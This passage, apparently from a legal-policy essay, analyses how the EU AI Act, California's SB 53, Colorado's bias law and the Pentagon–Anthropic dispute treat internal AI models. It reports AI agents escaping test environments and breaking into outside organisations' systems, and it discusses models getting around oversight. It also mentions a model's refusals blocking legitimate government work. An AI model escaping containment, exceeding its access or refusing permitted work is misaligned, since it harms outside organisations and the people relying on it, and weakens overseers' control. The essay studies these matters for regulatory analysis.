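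The remaining exemption, Article 2(6), covers scientific research, which the Act doesn't define. Pistillo therefore borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH distinguishes scientific research, which takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at developing a product or production process. By analogy, training a model to deceive people in order to study deception in a closed environment would be scientific research, while developing a better way to use computer chips during training would be product research. Most automated AI research at a frontier company would then fall outside the exemption.

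Pistillo acknowledges problems with the analogy. Scale is an unreliable guide because some pure science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN. Purpose is unreliable too, because a company may base its next product on a theoretical discovery. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also defines scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A company would prefer that definition to the one for chemicals.

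Pistillo's best argument may be that if the Act covered internal systems but excluded those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools and not its strongest ones. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this, although they may not have thought about it.

### The contrary reading

A company would first argue from the text of the EU AI Act that Article 55 does not cover models used only inside the company. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that put AI systems into service, but it applies to providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. Employees using a model at work are not a market in the ordinary sense. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. If an unreleased research model falls outside that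 definition, Article 55 cannot apply to it.

The company would then challenge the use of Recital 97, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo himself uses this rule to dismiss the part of Recital 109 that seems to excuse anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research. He could reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means, whereas that part of Recital 109 contradicts Article 2(6). That distinction is reasonable, but a court might decide that Recital 97 gives the phrase too broad a meaning.

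The Act's structure gives the company some support. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around market entry. Gori thinks applying the Commission's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation on which there is no clear consensus.

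Geography also weakens Pistillo's argument. He notes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union". A company that kept an internal model on American servers, and kept both the model and its output away from European staff, might avoid the Act without changing its research.

### Three internal models under both readings

Many models that employees use are also on sale in Europe. If one of these models has systemic risk, its developer already has duties under Article 55. The two readings differ over unreleased models, which are often the company's most capable. The table applies both readings to three such models.

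| Unreleased model | Pistillo's reading | Contrary reading |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype under test | Exempt until employees start using it for work | Exempt until release |
| A model that writes the company's code | Covered | Exempt, unless its work is essential to a product or service |
| A model that helps train its successor | Covered, unless the company built and uses it only for science | Probably exempt until release |

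The prototype is the easiest case because both readings exempt it, but the exemption may not last if the company later sells the model. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run and expects the provider to meet its duties throughout. Whether a company broke the law by testing a prototype carelessly might therefore depend on whether it later sells the model or deletes it, which makes little sense if the danger came from the test.

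The contrary reading becomes weaker for the coding model as companies automate more of their work. A developer could once plausibly call an internal programming assistant inessential to its products, but that is much harder to argue if models write 90% of the company's code, including the code for the chatbot it sells. Even if Recital 97 is read narrowly, such a model supports a service to other people.

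The model that trains its successor is the hardest to classify. The company could not easily use Article 2(6), because a general-purpose model that employees also use for other work was not "specifically developed" for science. The company would instead rely on the exclusion for models used in research before release. But it seems odd to call the model a prototype if it has been running experiments every day for six months and has become part of the laboratory's equipment. Pistillo's reading fits the facts better, although the contrary reading may fit the wording of Article 3(63) better.

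The exemptions can also leave out academic scientists. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that scientists who post models and code online with their papers may become liable under the Act, despite its stated aim of not interfering with science. An academic who shares work openly could therefore have obligations that a company avoids by keeping its model secret, though the systemic-risk duties would rarely apply to an academic's model.

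### The summer incidents and Europe's response

Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies. None of the three developers intended its model to attack a real organisation.

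Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Andrš (2026) reports in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI later found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the Commission could rely on OpenAI's duties for that model, but it would have to show how Sol contributed to the incident. OpenAI's duties for the internal model might depend on whether staff were already using it for ordinary work or had only tested it.

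Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before the public learned of them, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in an earlier case, in May, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. Soares reports that the Commission later acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required. The Commission evidently believed that at least the reporting duty could apply to a test.

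The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. In September it told Soares that duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from pre-training until retirement. By then it was sending formal requests for information, which can lead to an investigation.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, addressed the independent scientists who advise the Commission on the Act. The Commission had called the special meeting to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring how people use the models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out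 of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules", but did not name any company. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

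A Commission official then said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, in a statement that Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes in Italian. But the Act would start to apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took much the same position in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, saying that the law can apply "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

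Lawyers objected that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and does not mention effects on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. They saw this as a gap to close, though the companies would presumably see it as a defence. Regnier rejected their reading.

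The official's position also has a timing problem. A duty to report an incident can sensibly begin when a model escapes, but a duty to prevent the escape has to exist beforehand. If the Act did not apply until OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty under the Act to contain them before then.

The lifecycle theory from September avoids this problem, because the company would have owed the duty all along. It also has better support in Article 55, which mentions risks from a model's development. But it is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to apply the rules during testing, at least for a model that the company never sells. The Commission may have to choose between the two theories if a company challenges it in court.

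On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The people who described the plan said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That is closer to the lifecycle theory, but the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, which suggests it had not given up the other theory.

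OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the Commission as saying that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced proceedings against either company.

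Even formal proceedings would take time. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, allows a company to comment in writing on preliminary findings and see the Commission's file. OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened in July, before it had the power to impose fines. The Commission could answer that the duties had applied since August 2025.

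The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot apply to a model that was never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He thought it was more important to ask which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the company had fixed the problem. That would probably work better than a recall, but it would also let officials decide part of how a laboratory runs its experiments.

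Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. A rule that depends on the details of each incident is a poor guide to what companies must do in advance.

### How SB 53 handles internal use

SB 53 avoids most of this argument because it explicitly covers internal use, whether or not the company calls that use research. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

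The act therefore covers both the coding model and the model that trains its successor, if the company is large enough and the model used enough computing power. Its coverage of the prototype is less certain, because it does not make clear whether testing a model counts as using it. A cautious company would probably assess the risk of a model escaping from a test anyway, since a model can circumvent oversight during testing too.

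Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in this approach. The company must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the act does not define the word, so the threshold could be ten researchers using the model all day or a thousand employees. The state receives summaries of the assessments without the underlying data and cannot independently verify them. The act also does not specify which changes to an internal model require a new disclosure between regular reports.

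The last of these matters more for internal models than for released ones. Customers dislike products that change without warning, so companies usually release distinct versions. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model or give it new tools whenever they like. Anthropic estimates that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. Two quarterly reports would cover that period, and each could be accurate when the company wrote it but out of date a few weeks later.

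SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, and an attack on one technology company that injures nobody would normally fall far below its threshold. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, which lets the Commission consider smaller failures that may be warnings of larger ones. That makes the EU's rule about which dangers matter the better one, although California's law is clearer about which models it covers.

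The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would do less than either. It would let officials request code, training data and model weights from developers. But it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, and Kwon and Casper conclude that its enforcement provisions would not apply to systems that stay inside.

California's internal-use duty limits research only mildly. It makes companies think about a subject the state has chosen, but it does not forbid any experiment or require a particular test. The main legal risk comes from the summaries, which a court could treat as compelled opinions even though they are confidential.

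### Whether outside effects should replace the research label

The Commission official's idea would be harder for companies to evade than the text of the AI Act. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that firms could avoid the Act by organising work as research and development. A rule based on outside effects would depend on facts a company can't so easily relabel, such as whether its model broke into someone else's computers. It would leave contained experiments alone, however strange or commercially valuable they were, and would apply once an experiment harmed someone outside the company.

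Such a rule would also fit the reason for protecting research, which is that scientists need freedom to choose their questions and methods. That freedom has never included using other people's property without permission. Like ethics board review, the rule should count only an experiment's direct effects, not what others do with its published findings.

A rule based only on outside effects makes a company's duties depend partly on luck. Suppose two companies test how well a model can hack, using equally weak containment. One model finds the gap and attacks a bank, while the other happens not to look for it. Under this rule, the first company faces an investigation and the second has no duties, although both took the same risk. Courts accept this kind of luck when they award compensation, since only the bank has lost anything. But luck is a poor basis for prevention, and if the harm is irreversible,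 the rule will apply too late to help.

If a rule requires effects on the *EU* market, whether a containment failure brings a company under EU law might also depend on which website its model happened to attack. According to Punto Informatico, the agents in this year's incidents attacked European, Australian and American sites. The requirement makes sense as a limit on the Commission's jurisdiction, but it gives a laboratory in California very little guidance on how carefully to run a test.

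Companies might also argue that they did not choose the effect. Gori told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a product left its control against its will. This is fair for ordinary products, since a carmaker should not have to pay for what a thief does with a stolen prototype. But an AI agent leaving the company's control is often the danger that the test should guard against. A useful rule would therefore have to cover what the company did to prevent the escape, which means examining its conduct before any effect occurred.

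A better trigger would be whether an experiment could directly affect outsiders if its containment failed. A company that tests a model's hacking skills, or gives an internal agent access to the internet, would have to assess how the model might escape and take precautions that match the danger. An actual escape would lead to reports, investigations and possibly fines. The recombinant DNA guidelines similarly matched containment to danger, whether a scientist's motives were academic or commercial.

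This approach would still interfere with research somewhat. Someone has to decide which escapes are foreseeable and which precautions are adequate, and a regulator that decides this in enough detail will be choosing methods. The duty could also cover a large share of the work at a frontier company, because agents that write code and run experiments often have wide access to computers. But it would leave the company free to study any subject and reach any conclusion, and it would barely regulate a small model on an isolated machine.

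It would do less about a model that trains its successor. That model may never connect to an outside computer, and any flaw it passes on might appear only after the company has sold the successor to millions of people. The usual duties would apply to the successor by then, but investigators may struggle to trace the flaw to research from a year earlier. A regular report on internal use, like California's, is more useful here than waiting for an effect, especially if the company must update it when the model's role in research changes substantially.

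## Government demands about what a model says or is used for

California's SB 53 and the other frontier safety laws mostly don't regulate what a model says about politics or what customers use it for. Other American rules and contracts come closer to controlling both. In 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against biased decisions by AI systems, saying the law would force it to change the views its Grok model expresses. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Neither Colorado nor the Pentagon openly told a company what to research. Colorado relied mainly on a duty of care, assessments and disclosures, and the Pentagon on the terms of a contract.

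### Colorado's law against biased decisions

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. It aimed to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects a group. As xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out, a developer had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. It had to disclose how it evaluated and reduced those risks, and tell the state attorney general if discrimination had occurred or was reasonably likely. Businesses that used these systems had to adopt risk policies and write impact assessments. A violation could cost $20,000.

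Suppose an employer uses Grok to rank job applications, and a test shows that it ranks women below equally qualified men. The disclosure duties, which are procedural, would require xAI to report the problem. The duty of reasonable care probably requires more, such as changing Grok's instructions, retraining it, or warning employers not to use it for hiring. The act could therefore change how a model behaves, although no clause prescribed how to train one.

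xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. The company called developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). It said it would have to alter Grok's training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) to match the state's views on fairness and race. It objected especially to an exemption in the definition of algorithmic discrimination for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In xAI's view, this made it build one side of a political argument into its product.

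The complaint relied heavily on two Supreme Court cases. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because each site would be the designer's own expression.

The other was *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression, and reasoned that a state may not override those choices just because it wants a better balance of opinion. xAI claimed the same protection for the choices that shape Grok's answers.

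*Moody* also left xAI with two problems. First, the Court did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any editorial standard. When a model ranks job applicants, the result may likewise reflect patterns in its training data more than anyone's choice. Second, the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A challenger seeking to strike down a whole law on free speech grounds must normally show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Colorado's act covered plenty of software that scores loan applicants without expressing any opinion. xAI had a better chance with its narrower request to block the act only as it applied to xAI.

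The case stopped before Colorado had presented a full defence, and the attorney general's office declined to comment, as Mekelburg reported in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. The state's best argument would probably have been that anti-discrimination law regulates conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the military recruiting case, the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still not be a regulation of speech. A biased ranking of applicants is at least as close to conduct as that sign. xAI's own complaint supports the state's argument because it lists résumé screening, mortgage processing and medical summaries among Grok's uses. The exemption also allowed companies to promote diversity but did not require them to.

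xAI's best reply is that Grok is a single general-purpose model. If retraining it to rank applicants fairly also changes how it discusses the history of race, the state has affected speech that has nothing to do with hiring. But a developer can often change only the instructions in the version that employers use, so xAI would have needed evidence that narrower fixes fail. Its claim seems weak for hiring and lending. It is stronger for general conversation, which the act barely covered.

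The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks after the company sued. It argued that the law violated equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). All three parties then asked for a pause because legislators might replace the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge agreed and barred penalties for anything companies did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

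The legislature replaced the act in May 2026. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by automated decisions. The change removed most of what xAI had sued over, and no court had yet decided whether shaping Grok is protected expression.

### The order against "woke AI"

Federal agencies were applying their own standard of fairness to the models they bought while the Justice Department was helping xAI resist Colorado's. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits developers from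 deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order defines neutrality partly by naming what it opposes, above all diversity, equity and inclusion. If someone asks an agency's chatbot why women earn less than men on average, and the answer mentions discrimination, career breaks and choice of occupation, one official might consider it neutral and another ideological. A developer that wants to keep the contract therefore has a reason to avoid the answers the current administration is most likely to dislike.

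The implementing rules rely more on documents than on testing models' opinions. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued them in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A vendor normally has to supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its limits, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, including information about training and bias test results. The order itself directs officials to allow vendors different approaches and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

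The federal rules resemble SB 53's transparency duties but serve a different purpose. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how it handles catastrophic risk, and that disclosure doesn't imply a political view. Officials use the documents required under the federal rules to decide whether a model's answers are neutral enough for the government to buy it. If an agency decides they are not and the vendor fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

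### What the government may ask of a seller

A statute imposing these principles on every AI company would face strict scrutiny, but the government has much more freedom as a customer. An agency that wants a chatbot to explain tax forms can insist that it not argue for lower taxes. The difficult cases arise when the government uses a contract or grant to influence what the other party says elsewhere. Under the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, the government may not make someone give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it had no duty to offer.

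In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that barred doctors in federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The five justices in the majority reasoned that the government had chosen to pay for one service and not another, and that a clinic could still discuss abortion through a separate project paid for without the federal funds.

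*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) shows the limit on funding conditions. Congress offered money to fight HIV abroad, but most recipients had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some health organisations feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck down the requirement. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside it. The requirement was of the second kind, because an organisation could not profess a belief on the government's projects and then deny it on its own time.

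Under these cases, the "woke AI" order is probably lawful as long as it covers only the model that an agency buys. A developer could sell the government one version and give the public another, much as a clinic could run two projects. This is technically feasible, since Anthropic already sells a government version of Claude with its own usage rules. The order would be harder to defend if agencies refused to buy from a company because of its public chatbot's politics. That would resemble the government's demand for a university-wide audit of viewpoints at Harvard in return for research grants.

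Separate versions cost money, however, so a small company might apply the government's preferences to everything it sells. A company that objected to this cost would find little support in *Rust*, because the rule the justices upheld also required clinics to pay for separate facilities and staff if they wanted to do both kinds of work.

Contractors also have some protection for what they say about the government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish hauler in Kansas publicly criticised the county board, which then ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor from such retaliation, but that judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. The ruling became important when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

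### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the facts of the later dispute. The government version had fewer restrictions than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence gathering, but its usage policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means.

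In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all the limits and accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

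The two sides exchanged polite emails and draft contract language for three months while also arguing in public. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

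The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It works most naturally for goods a company already makes, such as steel or vaccines. It is unclear whether the government could also use it to rewrite the terms on which a company offers software. An order to drop the two prohibitions would not have required any work from Anthropic's researchers, since the prohibitions were only contract terms. But if Claude had refused a military task because of its training, the Pentagon might have needed Anthropic to train a different model. The government would then have been ordering researchers to build something they considered unsafe.

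Anthropic could have objected that such an order compelled speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) suggests that a company might have a claim under *303 Creative* if officials made it create custom expression, because language models are in a sense built out of expression. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the argument. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

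### The government's argument

The Pentagon had a serious case for insisting on its terms. It argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government, made the same argument on grounds of accountability, according to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The institute added that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

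Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the dispute was about who interprets the rules, because terms such as "mass surveillance" have no precise limit and an officer using Claude in an emergency should not have to guess how Anthropic defines them.

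The Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. An army could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call during a missile attack. Officials also pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the public version of Claude had refused some staff requests in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone thought the refusals were malicious, but the episode shows that a model's built-in limits can interfere with legitimate government work.

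These arguments easily justify buying from someone else. A city that hires a bus company can insist on choosing the routes and change companies if the owner refuses to serve one neighbourhood. But the arguments don't by themselves justify punishing the owner for saying publicly that the neighbourhood is dangerous, or telling the city's other suppliers never to hire the company's buses.

### The designation and the ruling for Anthropic

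On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the terms. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work.

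Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and, in August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that Amodei's public comments about the proper limits of military AI were protected speech, even though they concerned a contract negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

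She then found that the comments had been a substantial reason for the punishment. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology". Michael wrote in the Pentagon's risk memorandum that the danger had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government could still have won by showing that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin thought the history suggested it would not have. The two prohibitions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the disagreement became public.

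The technical case against Anthropic also failed. Michael warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not contest this. A new version reaches military systems only after the Pentagon and cloud providers have tested it. The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but Lin noted that they had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

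Other events made the stated fear harder to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence three days before he announced that the company was a danger to it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model to secure government systems.

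Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and had misapplied section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it covers hidden attacks, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all dealings with military contractors. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

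The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but does not guarantee it the Pentagon's business. Lin (2026) had already written, in her March order suspending the measures, that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to other suppliers.

### The ruling for the Pentagon

The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

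On 25 September the court upheld this designation two to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude in this sense by training it not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court did not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop Claude from doing work the military considered necessary.

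The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It held that Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk for refusing contract terms, not for its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Dorf on Law had made a good argument for that distinction in March, calling Anthropic's stance principled but adding that "the refusal itself is not speech". A baker who declines to supply a prison has likewise made a business decision, even if the reason is moral.

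Lin didn't dispute that the Pentagon could respond to a refusal by buying elsewhere. She asked why it had done so much more. The evidence of retaliation she described is strong, particularly for the public announcements. The Washington court considered a narrower measure, which removed Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. A military customer's distrust explains that measure better than it explains a government-wide ban.

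The majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply well beyond this dispute. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and much alignment research aims to make those refusals reliable. If that training can count as a supply-chain risk regardless of the developer's reasons, a company that wants military work has an incentive to build models that refuse less. The Pentagon probably would not object to a model that refuses to help terrorists, but developers could not be sure which other refusals it would accept.

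Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading fits the definition's use of "sabotage" and "maliciously." The majority can answer that Congress used different words in the two statutes and presumably did so deliberately.

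Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

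The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. For now, the California ruling blocks one designation and the government-wide ban, but the other designation remains in force. Contractors must still keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that designation covers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

### Comparing the demands and the penalties

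The table applies the four questions to Colorado's original act, the "woke AI" order and the Pentagon's demand, and adds what a company risked by refusing.

| Does the government choose... | Colorado's 2024 act | "Woke AI" order | Pentagon's terms for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The subject?** | Partly. Developers had to look for discrimination | Mostly no. Vendors may have to test for bias | No |
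| **The method?** | Indirectly, if reasonable care meant retraining | Indirectly, for the version sold to agencies | No, if only the contract changes. Yes, if Claude needs retraining |
| **The acceptable finding?** | Partly. The state defined which outcomes were discriminatory | Partly. Officials decide which answers are neutral | No. Anthropic could still call a use unsafe, but could not prohibit it |
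| **What the company publishes?** | Yes, some disclosures | Mostly no. Documents go to the agency | Not in the terms, but Lin found that officials punished public criticism |
| **Penalty for refusing** | Up to $20,000 per violation | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model | Loss of the contract and exclusion from Pentagon work, plus wider bans that Lin blocked |

The Pentagon's terms look mild when judged by these questions, even though they led to the harshest conflict, because the questions are about research and the Pentagon mainly wanted control over how a finished product was used. A company can lose that control and still study whatever it likes. Use and research are harder to separate when a model's limits come from training. Researchers decide during training what the model will refuse and how it will discuss politics, so a customer who wants different answers is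 asking for different research.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the demand. Colorado's act applied to any developer whose high-risk system affected people in the state, so xAI could avoid it only by giving up those customers. A vendor that dislikes the federal neutrality principles can decline to sell to agencies and keep the rest of its business. Anthropic's refusal would ordinarily have cost it a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. But the company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the agreement. Few companies could freely refuse terms backed by that threat.
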